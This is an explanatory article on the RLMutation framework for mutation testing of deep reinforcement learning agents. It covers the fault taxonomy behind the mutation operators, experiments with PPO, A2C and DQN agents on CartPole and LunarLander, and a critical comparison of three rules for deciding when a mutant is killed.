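# Mutation testing of deep reinforcement learning by Amin Nikanjam and colleagues

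## Mutation testing and how the study applied it to learning agents

RLMutation is a framework for measuring how well tests catch faults in reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The tester plants a known fault in a program, trains it, and checks whether the available tests can tell the faulty result from a sound one. If they can't, they would probably also miss a real fault of the same kind. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework. Mutation testing itself is a much older technique from ordinary software, where it is considerably easier to carry out.

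### Mutation testing of an ordinary program

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing in 1971, as a student. It evaluates a program's tests on the assumption that the program itself is correct.

Suppose a function allows a person to vote if `age >= 18`, and a tester checks that it refuses a ten-year-old and admits a forty-year-old. If someone changes `>=` to `>`, the function wrongly refuses everyone aged exactly 18, but both tests still pass because the change doesn't affect the results for ages 10 and 40. Only a test with age 18 gives different results on the two versions.

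The altered version is a mutant, and the rule that produced it ("replace `>=` with `>`") is a mutation operator. A test kills a mutant when its result on the mutant differs from its result on the original. In the usual procedure, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, describe it, the tester first throws out any test that the original program fails, then runs the remaining tests on every mutant and computes

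mutation score = number of mutants killed ÷ number of mutants generated.

Three more mutants of the voting function are `age < 18`, `age == 18` and `age >= 17`. The tests at 10 and 40 kill the first two but miss the third and the earlier mutant `age > 18`, so they score 2 out of 4. Adding a test at 18 raises the score to 3 out of 4, and adding one at 17 raises it to 4 out of 4. Surviving mutants can therefore show which tests are missing. But some survive because no test can kill them. If ages are whole numbers, for example, `age > 17` behaves exactly like `age >= 18`. Such equivalent mutants lower the score however good the tests are, and finding them can take a lot of work even in small programs.

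If the coupling hypothesis is right, a high score suggests that tests can catch more than one-character slips. According to the hypothesis, tests that detect all the simple mutants of a program will also detect a large percentage of the complex ones. This remains a hypothesis, and Tambon and colleagues are interested in the exceptions. They distinguish first-order mutants, which contain one planted fault, from higher-order mutants, which contain two or more. A pair of faults that is harder to detect than either fault alone is a more demanding check on a set of tests.

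### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the program under test is an agent that acts in an environment, usually a simulated one. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number. This repeats until the environment reaches a terminal state, such as the robot arriving at the door or falling into a trap. The full run is called an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over the long run. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents either the policy or the estimates that determine it.

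"Over the long run" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward in fifty steps are not normally worth the same. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the exchange rate. The return from time t onwards is

Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

and the value of a policy in a given state is the return the agent can expect when it starts there and follows that policy.

One of the faults that RLMutation inserts is a missing discount factor, γ. Suppose a robot loses one point for each of two steps across a room and gains ten for the third, which takes it through the door. With γ = 0.9 the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. With γ = 0.5 it is −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, so reaching the door is barely worthwhile. Without discounting it is 8. If a programmer forgets the discount factor, the agent therefore learns from the wrong returns, even though nothing crashes and the code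 looks reasonable.

### What changes for a learning agent

The logic of the voting function is in its source code, so changing a character changes the behaviour at once. An agent's source code mostly sets up the learning, and the behaviour ends up in the numerical weights of the network. The tester therefore has to plant the fault before training the agent, which takes far more computation than recompiling a function. The fault's effect is also less direct, since an agent can sometimes compensate for the fault as it learns and perform about as well as one trained without it.

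A test for a reinforcement learning agent is an environment with chosen physical parameters, for example a simulated cart that has to balance a heavier pole than usual. The agent runs in this test environment for some episodes, and the tester records the reward. A reward of 380 can only be judged by comparing it with what a healthy agent, one trained without a planted fault, earns in the same environment. A supervised learning model, such as an image classifier, learns from examples with known answers, and its developers keep some of those examples back for testing. Lu (2023), in *Testing-based Machine Learning Systems Safety Strengthening*, a doctoral thesis at Peking University, explains that there is no comparable body of test data for a reinforcement learning agent because it learns from interaction with its environment.

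Healthy agents also differ from one another. Training starts from random weights, and chance also affects which actions the agent tries and which situations it meets, so training the same correct program with different random seeds produces different agents. In the voting example, a single difference in output was enough to reveal the fault, because the same program always gives the same answer to the same input. A difference between two trained agents could come from either the fault or the seed, so a single difference isn't enough to show that there is a fault.

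Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) had already met this problem in *DeepCrime* with supervised networks, where the same network, trained several times, can give different outputs for the same input. Building on earlier work by Jahangirova and Tonella, they trained the original and the faulty version many times each and compared the two groups statistically. RLMutation follows this approach. Its mutants are groups of agents, each group trained with the same fault, and a test environment kills a mutant when the group's results differ sufficiently from those of a group of healthy agents. The kill rule defines how much difference is sufficient, and much of the study depends on which rule is chosen.

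### From image classifiers to agents

Ma and colleagues presented DeepMutation as the first mutation testing technique made for deep learning. Eight of its operators change the training data or the training program, such as by mislabelling some examples or removing a layer from the network. Another eight alter the trained network directly, without retraining it. Experiments on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, revealed a problem with the score. A large test set nearly always contains at least one image that a mutant gets wrong, which is enough to kill the mutant. The team therefore counted how many classes of image the tests could kill in each mutant. They also stated that their operators did not aim to simulate human mistakes.

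DeepCrime bases its mutation operators on real faults. Humbatova and colleagues reviewed three existing studies of faults in deep learning systems, including the forum posts and code repositories behind them, and extracted 35 operators, of which they implemented 24. They sensibly left out faults that inevitably crash the program, because any test would catch those. The argument for realism is that a score based on arbitrary changes is a poor measure of how well a test set catches the mistakes developers make. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) returns to the unsettled question of whether mutants behave like real faults. It notes that fault localisation and several other techniques now depend on such mutants and could mislead their users if they don't.

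Yuteng Lu, Weidi Sun and Meng Sun applied mutation testing to reinforcement learning in a 2021 conference paper and a longer 2022 journal article, *Towards Mutation Testing of Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They defined operators for agents, designed test environments by hand, and judged a mutant by comparing its average reward with that of a healthy agent. Tambon and colleagues, who knew of no other work on the subject at the time, started from these operators. They objected that the earlier study covered only one type of algorithm, that some of its operators were not based on documented faults, and that it did not examine combinations of faults. Comparing one healthy agent with one faulty agent also makes the result depend heavily on the random seeds.

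The field has grown since. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, 57% of them from 2023 and 2024. The main challenges they list include randomness that makes fault detection inconsistent and validation that relies on simple tasks. RLMutation addresses the randomness directly but, like most related work, relies on simple tasks for validation. Newer mutation tools have appeared. *µPRL*, presented in May 2025, draws its operators from a new taxonomy of real reinforcement learning faults. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DRLMutation*, developed 107 operators and tried them in five environments, including the driving simulator CARLA. By comparison, RLMutation is early and small, with eleven operators and two environments.

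### The authors and the experimental set-up

Florian Tambon and Vahid Majdinasab are equal first authors of the RLMutation paper, and Amin Nikanjam, Foutse Khomh and Giuliano Antoniol are co-authors. All of them were then at Polytechnique Montréal. Nikanjam, a research associate there before he moved to Huawei Canada, was also lead author of the 2022 taxonomy of reinforcement learning faults from which several of the planted faults come. Tambon and colleagues published the paper at ICST, the IEEE conference on software testing, verification and validation, held in Dublin in April 2023. Funding came from Quebec and Canadian research funds and from DEEL, a project with an aerospace research consortium whose industrial partners were Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier. Such companies have an obvious interest in whether learned controllers can be tested, but the experiments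 cover only two small benchmark problems.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The agent earns one point for each time step before the pole falls, up to 500. In LunarLander, which is harder, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags.

The team trained agents with three widely used algorithms. DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates the return from each available action and favours the action with the highest estimate. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience collected under older versions of its policy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) adjust the policy itself and are on-policy, meaning they learn from fresh experience collected under the current version. All three came from Stable-Baselines3, a public library of ready-made implementations. Using tested code lowers the chance of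 mistaking the effect of an accidental bug for that of a planted one. The library also let the team plant a fault by overriding only the relevant piece of code.

For every combination of environment, algorithm and fault, the team trained 20 agents with different seeds. Each finished agent then played 10 episodes with a fixed seed, so that all agents faced the same episodes. The healthy agents gave these baselines:

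| Environment | Algorithm | Training steps per agent | Mean reward of 20 healthy agents (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 200,000 | 500 (0) |
| CartPole | A2C | 1,000,000 | 500 (0) |
| CartPole | DQN | 50,000 | 414 (143) |
| LunarLander | PPO | 2,000,000 | 262 (16) |
| LunarLander | A2C | 2,000,000 | 141 (56) |
| LunarLander | DQN | 100,000 | 155 (84) |

The spread of the healthy agents' scores matters as much as their mean. Every healthy PPO agent on CartPole reached the maximum of 500, so a fault that lowered each agent's score by 50 points would be obvious. Healthy DQN agents on the same task averaged 414 with a standard deviation of 143, so a 50-point drop is about a third of a standard deviation and could easily be due to the random seeds. Since no agent can score above 500, these figures also imply that some healthy DQN agents did very badly. For example, fifteen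 agents at 500 and five at around 156 would produce nearly the same mean and standard deviation.

"Healthy" therefore describes the code and doesn't guarantee good performance. LunarLander's documentation considers an episode solved at 200 points, and the average healthy A2C or DQN agent scored below that. Faults are probably harder to recognise in these configurations, because the healthy agents have less good performance to lose and their results vary more.

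The experiments require a lot of computation for such small tasks. PPO and A2C each had 12 faulty configurations per environment, one more than the number of operators because one operator had two variants. DQN had 10 because two of the configurations did not apply to it. Across the two environments, that makes 68 mutant configurations and 6 healthy ones. At 20 agents each, the design implies about 1,480 training runs, not counting any that combine two faults. At the step counts in the table, those runs total roughly 1.4 billion simulated time steps.

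## Eleven mutation operators and the faults behind them

Tambon and colleagues say they based their eleven mutation operators on real faults that earlier researchers had catalogued. Two of the team, Nikanjam and Khomh, had helped compile the main catalogue. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) presented that catalogue as the first of its kind. Some of the operators follow it closely, while others have little to do with it.

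### The fault taxonomy

Nikanjam and colleagues looked for faults on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, a code-sharing site. On Stack Overflow, they searched for posts tagged with reinforcement learning or with one of four software frameworks: OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce. They found 2,072 posts and kept the 329 with an accepted answer, so that someone had at least confirmed the diagnosis. They also took 432 closed problem reports from the frameworks' GitHub pages.

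Nikanjam and colleagues read all 761 items by hand. They discarded items that were unrelated to fixing a bug, concerned a defect in the framework itself or an ordinary programming error, or had a cause they couldn't determine. They also excluded faults that could occur in any neural network program, because others had already catalogued those. Two team members labelled the items, the others commented and proposed new labels, and the team settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. This left 27 faults, which they sorted into 11 types. Four types have only one example each.

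To find out whether practitioners recognised the types, they emailed 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement learning projects on GitHub or given accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Nineteen replied, eight researchers and eleven developers. Respondents said whether they had encountered each type and, if so, whether it was minor or major and easy or hard to deal with. The last column of the table shows which RLMutation operators were later based on each type.

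| Fault type | Labelled faults | Never met it | Met it, major and hard | RLMutation operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stepping of the environment | 1 | 63% | 5% | Missing State Update |
| Missing terminal state | 2 | 42% | 5% | Missing Terminal State |
| Missing reset or closing of the environment | 3 | 37% | 0% | none |
| Missing exploration | 1 | 11% | 63% | none |
| Suboptimal exploration rate | 3 | 11% | 42% | none |
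| Wrong update rule | 1 | 11% | 32% | No Reverse, Incorrect Loss Function |
| Suboptimal network update frequency | 2 | 16% | 37% | none |
| Wrong network update | 5 | 16% | 37% | No Discount Factor |
| Wrong calculation of gradients | 4 | 32% | 16% | none |
| Wrong output | 4 | 53% | 5% | none |
| Wrong activation for output | 1 | 42% | 0% | none |

Stepping the environment means making the simulation carry out the agent's action and advance to the next state. The update frequency matters in algorithms such as DQN, which keep a second, slower-changing copy of the network to stabilise learning. The two output types concern the network's last layer. For example, a developer might choose a function that maps every output to between 0 and 1 when the output should be a reward of any size.

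With 19 respondents, each person accounts for about five percentage points, so the gap between 37% and 42% is one person's answer. The larger differences are more informative. Twelve of the 19 called missing exploration both major and hard, and only two had never encountered it. Twelve had never encountered missing stepping, the source of one of the operators. The survey doesn't measure how often any fault occurs, and the few people who answered may not be typical. But many of them rejected some fault types, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the researchers proposed.

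### Operators that falsify experience

An agent records each step as a tuple (state, action, reward, next state) and learns from these records. RLMutation's four environment-level operators falsify what the agent receives from the environment.

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor. It loses 1 point for moving from A to B, loses 2 for crossing a wet patch from B to C, and earns 10 for going from C through the door. The table shows what three of the operators might do to the record of the second step.

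| Version | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | B | forward | −2 | C |
| Repeat | B | forward | −1 | B |
| Mangled | B | forward | 10 | B |
| Random | B | forward | 10 | door |

Repeat returns the reward and state that the agent received one step earlier, so the robot seems to stay at B after moving forward. Mangled picks a reward and a next state that don't belong together. Here it combines the 10 points for reaching the door with an arrival at B, which never happens in this corridor. Random takes both values from one real experience, but not from the step the agent has just taken. In this example, the agent receives 10 points and the door as its next state, although the robot was two steps away.

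The fourth operator, Reward Noise, adds a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the reward and leaves the states unchanged. The agent might receive −1.6 or −2.7 instead of −2, for example. If the noise averages zero, much of it should cancel out over thousands of steps, which would make this the mildest of the four operators.

Each of these operators acts at a given step with some probability. Tambon and colleagues set this probability to 100% throughout, so that the results wouldn't depend on which steps the fault hit. They concede that this may not be realistic for sensor failures. Under Mangled or Random at that setting, the agent hardly ever sees the true consequence of an action, so it is no surprise that these two were easy to detect.

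### Operators that break the learning rule

The five agent-level operators imitate mistakes in coding the algorithm. No Discount Factor drops γ from the calculation of returns. For DQN this turned out to be harder to implement than it sounds. DQN adjusts its estimate for an action towards the target

y = r + γ · (1 − d) · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest return that the network expects from any action a′ in that state. The number d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, so the factor (1 − d) stops the agent from counting on rewards after the end. Without discounting, the target should become r + (1 − d) · max Q(s′, a′). In the team's first version the code had d where it should have had 1 − d. The agent therefore ignored the future at every ordinary step and counted on it only once the episode was over. The team corrected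 this in February 2023 and supplied newly trained agents. It is a good illustration of how quietly such a slip can pass, even among people who plant faults for a living.

Missing Terminal State removes the signal that an episode has ended, which is equivalent to setting d to 0 in the formula above. On CartPole, the agent then learns as if it could keep earning reward after the pole falls, so it has less reason to keep the pole upright.

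No Reverse changes the order in which a program adds up rewards. A simple program works backwards from the last reward. With γ = 0.9 and the corridor's rewards of −1, −2 and 10, the return is 10 from the third step, −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 from the second, and −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3 from the first. If the programmer forgets to reverse the list, the same loop runs forwards and gives −1 for the first step, −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9 for the second, and 10 + 0.9 × (−2.9) = 7.39 for the third. Each action now gets credit for what happened before it, so the first two steps look like losses even though they lead to the door. The operator doesn't apply to DQN, which learns from individual steps and doesn't add up an episode's rewards this way.

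Missing State Update keeps the agent's record of its current state fixed even as the actual state changes. In the corridor, the agent would record the second step as (A, forward, −2, C) and the third as (A, forward, 10, door). The last agent-level operator, Incorrect Loss Function, replaces the formula that measures how wrong the network's estimates are. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this measure, so a wrong formula can push them in a useless direction.

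Two policy-level operators change the neural network or its training. Policy Activation Change replaces the activation function, the non-linear function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. The experiments use ReLU and sigmoid as replacements, but only sigmoid for DQN, where ReLU is already the default. Policy Optimizer Change replaces the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It keeps the original learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. This operator arguably introduces two problems at once, because a learning rate that suits one optimizer can be far too small or too large for another.

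### How closely the operators follow real faults

The agent-level operators have the best claim to be based on real reinforcement learning faults. The paper links all five to fault types in the taxonomy, but those types contain only nine labelled faults in total. It links both No Reverse and Incorrect Loss Function to the "wrong update rule" type, which has only one example, so they are unlikely to both reproduce a fault from the data.

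The match between operator and fault type can also be loose. The team assigned No Discount Factor to "wrong network update", which Nikanjam and colleagues illustrate with updating the wrong network or leaving out the update statement. A missing γ seems closer to a wrong update rule. The team linked Missing State Update to the failure to step the environment, but under this operator the environment does advance, and only the agent's record of the state stays behind. A programmer could plausibly make this mistake by forgetting the line `state = next_state`, but it differs from the error in the taxonomy.

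Both policy-level operators come from DeepCrime, which draws on real faults in supervised learning. Relying on supervised learning faults doesn't seem a serious weakness. Developers build and train an agent's network with much the same tools as an image classifier, and there is no obvious reason they wouldn't also choose the wrong activation function. The reinforcement learning taxonomy doesn't show whether they do, because Nikanjam and colleagues deliberately left out general neural network faults.

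Tambon and colleagues justify the four environment-level operators by the possibility of a faulty sensor, a mistake in the design of the environment, or an attack. They cite earlier research on corrupted and noisy rewards, but no bug report. The operators derive from ones that Lu, Sun and Sun proposed in their 2022 article. Three of theirs, which raised, lowered or destabilised rewards, became Reward Noise. Another four, which delayed, repeated or falsified states, correspond roughly to Repeat, Mangled and Random.

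That accounts for seven of the 19 operators in the earlier article. Tambon and colleagues left out the other 12, most often because they had found no real faults matching them. For example, they rejected shuffling the replay priority, which changes how an agent chooses past experiences to learn from again. They excluded adding or removing neurons in the input or output layer because this tends to crash the program. They considered tampering with a Q-table, which stores return estimates for small problems without a neural network, too specific to simple Q-learning. Changing the precision with which a program divides a continuous space did not apply to their experiments, which had no such spaces.

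Mangled would have had trouble passing the same test, because it is hard to think of a sensor or a bug that returns a random state with an unrelated reward at every step of training. Repeat is easier to believe, since a stuck sensor could well deliver an old reading. At most seven operators can therefore fairly be described as "based on real faults", and the evidence for two of those comes from another kind of program.

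### The gap on exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated return may never discover a better one. DQN commonly addresses this with an epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Developers usually start with a high ε and reduce it as the agent learns.

The first example in Nikanjam and colleagues' paper is a missing exploration fault. A developer on Stack Overflow had written a DQN agent for CartPole whose reward had stopped improving at a disappointing level. The agent always chose the action its network rated highest. The accepted answer was to take a random action with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n, so that the agent acts randomly all the time at the start, half the time by episode 30 and a quarter of the time by episode 60.

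None of the eleven operators removes exploration, though adding one that did would have needed no new set-up, because RLMutation uses the same algorithm on the same task. Lu, Sun and Sun had two relevant operators, one that switched the exploration method and one that changed ε. Tambon and colleagues rejected both as specific to Q-learning, the family that includes DQN, and as "not observed" among the faults they had.

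The first reason is accurate but not very convincing, since they kept No Reverse, which doesn't apply to DQN. The second is hard to reconcile with the taxonomy, which lists three faults under "suboptimal exploration rate" and gives epsilon as the example in its description of that type. Even if none of the three concerned epsilon itself, a bad schedule for reducing exploration would still have been a documented fault to imitate. PPO and A2C explore by drawing each action from probabilities that the policy assigns, so they would have needed a separate operator.

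Because of this omission, a set of test environments could kill every RLMutation mutant without giving direct evidence that it would catch the fault that most survey respondents considered major and hard. Six other fault types have no operator, including wrong calculation of gradients and wrong output, which have four labelled faults each. Some of the output faults may crash the program, which would be a good reason to leave them out, but Tambon and colleagues don't discuss these types one by one.

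### Writing an algorithm and using one

*µPRL* raises a broader objection. It argues that RLMutation imitates mistakes people make when they write a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch, though it acknowledges that RLMutation also includes some faults that users of a ready-made library could commit. *µPRL* focuses on those users, who are more likely to choose bad settings than to get the algorithm wrong.

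The *µPRL* team also had doubts about the sources used for the earlier taxonomy. OpenAI Gym provides environments but no learning algorithms, Tensorforce was no longer maintained, and Keras-rl had received no updates since November 2019. They instead searched GitHub for projects that use Stable-Baselines3, the library that RLMutation runs on. They selected 1,120 problem reports and code changes from these projects and added 1,667 posts from Stack Overflow and two related sites, for a total of 2,787 items.

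Two members of the team judged each post. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.546 at first and rose to 0.926 after they met to discuss their disagreements. The first figure is below the 0.667 that the team cites as a minimum for reliable data, which suggests that even specialists find these faults hard to classify. The boundaries between fault types in the older taxonomy probably deserve some caution too.

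The new taxonomy has 45 fault types and retains six of the earlier eleven. Many of the additions are poor design choices in otherwise correct programs. The largest entry is a badly designed reward function, with 15 items, and a suboptimal discount factor has seven. Missing stepping of the environment, the fault type behind Missing State Update, doesn't appear. Exploration faults appear in both the earlier collection and the new one, which has nine items, including two where ε was wrong and two where exploration was missing.

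The team derived 15 operators from these types and implemented eight, all of which change a numerical setting. For example, µPRL tries other values of the discount factor γ, whereas RLMutation removes discounting. µPRL also has an operator that changes the lowest exploration rate DQN reaches during training, which fills part of RLMutation's gap.

The objection is less damaging given RLMutation's purpose. Tambon and colleagues say they chose Stable-Baselines3 partly to imitate faults in users' own custom code. People do write such code. Some respondents to the 2021 survey complained that the frameworks were too complicated, and one said that writing everything from scratch was apparently "the only way to have full control of what's going on". When the µPRL team checked conference papers for popular frameworks, they noticed that many researchers had used custom implementations, while only seven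 papers used Stable-Baselines3. This is evidence about researchers, but companies may well rely more on libraries. No Reverse has little relevance for a developer who only configures a library, because the library already adds up the rewards in the right order.

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), a group that again included Nikanjam and Khomh, later examined 927 Stack Overflow posts on deep reinforcement learning. They studied developers' challenges in general, so their results would need further sorting before anyone could turn them into mutation operators.

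Li and colleagues used a different approach for DRLMutation in October 2025. They started with the parts of a deep reinforcement learning system and worked through combinations of what to alter, how to alter it and how to inject the change. They did this for both the training process and the trained agent, whereas RLMutation injects faults only in training. They then filtered out unsuitable combinations, which left 107 operators.

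A systematic search of this kind doesn't depend on which problems people reported on a public website, so it can include faults that nobody has complained about yet. But it gives no reason to think that any particular operator resembles a mistake developers make. Li and colleagues instead assessed the operators by their effects. They found that most could damage an agent's decisions without disturbing normal training. That is useful in a planted fault, because a developer would probably notice a visibly failed training run before testing the agent.

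## Three rules for deciding that a mutant is killed

To determine whether a mutant is killed, RLMutation compares the rewards of 20 agents trained with a fault to those of 20 agents trained without it. Tambon and colleagues tried three kill rules, which they called AVG, R and DtR, on the same agents. The choice of rule changed the result for about one mutant in five.

### AVG: comparing agents in pairs

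AVG extends the rule of Lu, Sun and Sun, who divided the average reward of one mutant agent by that of one healthy agent and declared the mutant killed if the ratio was below 0.8. Tambon and colleagues form 20 such pairs, raise the threshold to 0.9, and require at least 80% of the ratios (16 of 20) to fall below it. If a healthy agent scores 500 and its mutant partner 430, the ratio is 0.86, which counts towards a kill under the new threshold but not under the old one.

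The team chose 80% because it is roughly the statistical power that the second rule, R, requires. This is a weak reason, because power is a test's chance of detecting a real difference, which has no particular connection to the share of pairs in which the mutant does worse.

Ratios are also misleading when scores can be negative, as in LunarLander, where a crash subtracts 100 points. If the healthy agent averages −50 and the mutant −200, the ratio is 4, so the mutant looks better than the healthy agent. Something like this may have happened with DQN on LunarLander, where six very different mutants, including ones with random experience and a wrong loss function, all had exactly 95% of their ratios below the threshold. A single healthy agent with a negative average would explain the pattern.

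### R: comparing the two groups

R applies DeepCrime's statistical test to rewards instead of classification accuracy. It has three conditions:

- The p-value must be below 0.05. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect.
- Cohen's d must be at least 0.5. This is the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation.
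- The power must be at least 0.8. Here, power is the probability that a test with this many agents would detect a difference of the observed size. If it is too low, the result is inconclusive, and Tambon and colleagues record the mutant as not killed.

With 20 agents in each group, the power condition is the strictest. In an ordinary comparison of two means, a power of 0.8 requires a d of about 0.9, so any mutant that meets the power condition also passes the d threshold of 0.5. For example, healthy A2C agents on LunarLander averaged 141 with a standard deviation of 56. If a mutant group averaged 100 with the same spread, d would be 0.73 and the p-value about 0.03, but the power would be only about 0.6, so the mutant would survive. R would kill it only if its agents averaged about 90 or less.

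Because R is strict, it should misclassify a group of healthy agents as a mutant less than 1% of the time, if rewards roughly follow a bell curve.

### DtR: comparing distances

Some faults make a few agents score badly while the rest learn despite the fault. Those few bad scores increase the standard deviation, which can prevent R from detecting the fault. Tambon and colleagues devised DtR because they didn't want to discard such outliers, which may be caused by the fault itself.

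The procedure first draws two samples of ten from the 20 healthy agents and measures the distance between their reward distributions. It then does the same with ten healthy agents and ten mutant agents. Repeating both steps many times gives a list of healthy-to-healthy distances and a list of healthy-to-mutant distances, which R's statistical test compares. If the fault matters, the healthy-to-mutant distances should be larger.

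The measure is the Hellinger distance, whose standard definition is

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the two samples that fall on score i. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no score in common. For example, if ten agents all score 500 in one sample, while nine score 500 and one scores 200 in the other, the distance is about 0.23.

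The formula printed in the paper lacks the square roots on P and Q. This is most likely a misprint, since the paper cites a standard textbook for the definition. The printed formula would give 0.10 in this example and would understate the distance between widely spread groups. For instance, two samples of ten agents whose 20 scores all differ would be 0.32 apart instead of 1.

Missing Terminal State with PPO on CartPole shows how R and DtR can disagree. Every healthy agent scored 500, and only one of the 20 mutant agents fell below 450. If the other 19 also scored 500, R can't kill the mutant, because Cohen's d is about 0.32 however badly the one agent did. A worse score raises the standard deviation in proportion to the difference between the means.

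Under DtR, the distance between two healthy samples is always 0 in this case. About half of the mutant samples include the failing agent, and those samples are 0.23 away from the healthy ones. Comparing a list of zeros with a list that is half zeros and half 0.23 gives a d of about 1.4, which is large enough to kill the mutant. This matches the published results, in which R missed this mutant and DtR killed it.

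### Results on the original environments

The team first applied the rules in the unmodified environments where the agents had trained. Counting the published verdicts gives these totals:

| Environment | Algorithm | Mutants | Killed by AVG | Killed by R | Killed by DtR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole | A2C | 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| CartPole | DQN | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
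| LunarLander | PPO | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | | 68 | 44 (65%) | 49 (72%) | 57 (84%) |

The choice of rule matters more than these totals suggest. All three rules killed every mutant produced by six operators: Mangled, Random, No Reverse, Missing State Update, Incorrect Loss Function, and the switch to the SGD optimizer. These operators account for 34 of the 68 mutants. Of the other 34, AVG killed 10, R killed 15 and DtR killed 23.

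DtR killed every mutant that either of the other rules killed. R killed all but one of the mutants that AVG killed. The exception was the sigmoid activation with DQN on LunarLander, where 16 of the 20 ratios were below 0.9. AVG would not have killed that mutant if only 15 had been.

AVG's total is low largely because of the 80% requirement. With a simple majority of pairs, AVG would have killed 48 mutants, almost as many as R. The difference in totals therefore reflects the team's choice of threshold more than the use of ratios. The two rules would still have disagreed about individual mutants.

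The published result for DQN without discounting came from agents trained with the faulty first version of the code. After the team's correction, the share of CartPole ratios below the threshold fell from 100% to 55%, short of the required 80%. The mutant therefore no longer counts as killed under AVG, which lowers AVG's total to 43, but it is still killed under R and DtR. Nothing changed on LunarLander, where 95% of the ratios remained below the threshold.

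The paper states that R killed more mutants than AVG in every configuration except DQN on LunarLander, but the published verdicts show ties for DQN on CartPole and PPO on LunarLander. With the corrected agents, R kills more mutants than AVG for DQN on CartPole, and only PPO on LunarLander remains a tie.

### What a ratio of 45% means

Tambon and colleagues show the limits of R with a mutant that removes discounting from A2C on LunarLander. The ratio was below 0.9 in 45% of the 20 pairs, but R did not kill the mutant, while DtR did. They suggest that in such cases a few agents perform very differently from the rest, which a comparison of averages can miss.

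But 45% is hardly evidence of a fault here, because healthy A2C agents differ so much on LunarLander that pairs of them would often fall below the threshold too. If their scores are normally distributed with the reported mean and standard deviation, about 43% of healthy-to-healthy ratios would be below 0.9. The mutant therefore looks like a healthy program by AVG's measure. DtR's result may reflect a real change in the spread of the scores or only chance, and the published verdicts aren't enough to tell which.

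R and DtR both killed the mutant that gave A2C the ReLU activation function on LunarLander, but by the same calculation, the mutant agents were probably better than the healthy ones. Only 20% of the ratios were below 0.9, far fewer than healthy pairs would produce. Ordinary mutation testing counts any change in behaviour as a kill, so this one would be legitimate, but few developers would say that the test had caught a fault.

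DtR missed 11 mutants, and AVG and R also missed them all. One was Reward Noise with DQN on LunarLander, where 60% of the ratios were below the threshold. Tambon and colleagues think the healthy agents varied too much for the difference to stand out. That is plausible, but the fault may also have done little harm. About 45% of healthy pairs would fall below the threshold in this configuration, so the excess is only about three pairs out of 20. If the noise mostly cancels out during training, this is nearly an equivalent mutant and should not count as killed.

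### Do more kills make a better rule?

Tambon and colleagues describe DtR as an improvement on R because it kills more mutants in the same environment. Killing more mutants is an improvement only if the rule doesn't also kill correct programs. A rule that killed every program would have the highest total and be useless. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate for any of the three rules, which would show how often a rule declares a kill when both groups come from the same correct program.

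DtR is a particular concern because R's test assumes independent observations, but DtR applies it to distances between samples drawn repeatedly from the same 40 agents. Drawing more samples makes the p-value smaller without adding any information about the fault. If one group of 20 happened to get unlucky seeds, the samples will reflect that no matter how many are drawn.

The way the healthy samples are drawn could matter too. The paper says only that each contains 10 of the 20 agents. If two healthy samples were drawn separately, they would share five agents on average, which would make them look more alike, while a healthy sample and a mutant sample never share any. The healthy-to-mutant distances would then tend to be larger than the healthy-to-healthy ones even if the fault had no effect. Splitting the healthy agents into two halves would avoid the overlap, but not the problem of repeated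 sampling.

DtR's sensitivity to outliers can also make it mistake a correct program for a mutant. Suppose a correct CartPole program trains one failing agent in every 40 runs. The chance that the first 20 agents are all perfect and the next 20 include at least one failure is about 24%. DtR would then declare the second group a mutant, by the same reasoning as in the Missing Terminal State example. This error could affect four of DtR's eight additional kills over R, which came from PPO and A2C on CartPole, where every healthy agent had scored exactly 500.

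The additional kills could still be correct. Missing Terminal State is a serious mistake, and DtR's kills of it may well be valid. But R's kills deserve more confidence, because R requires a large difference and uses each agent only once.

### Testing the test on healthy models

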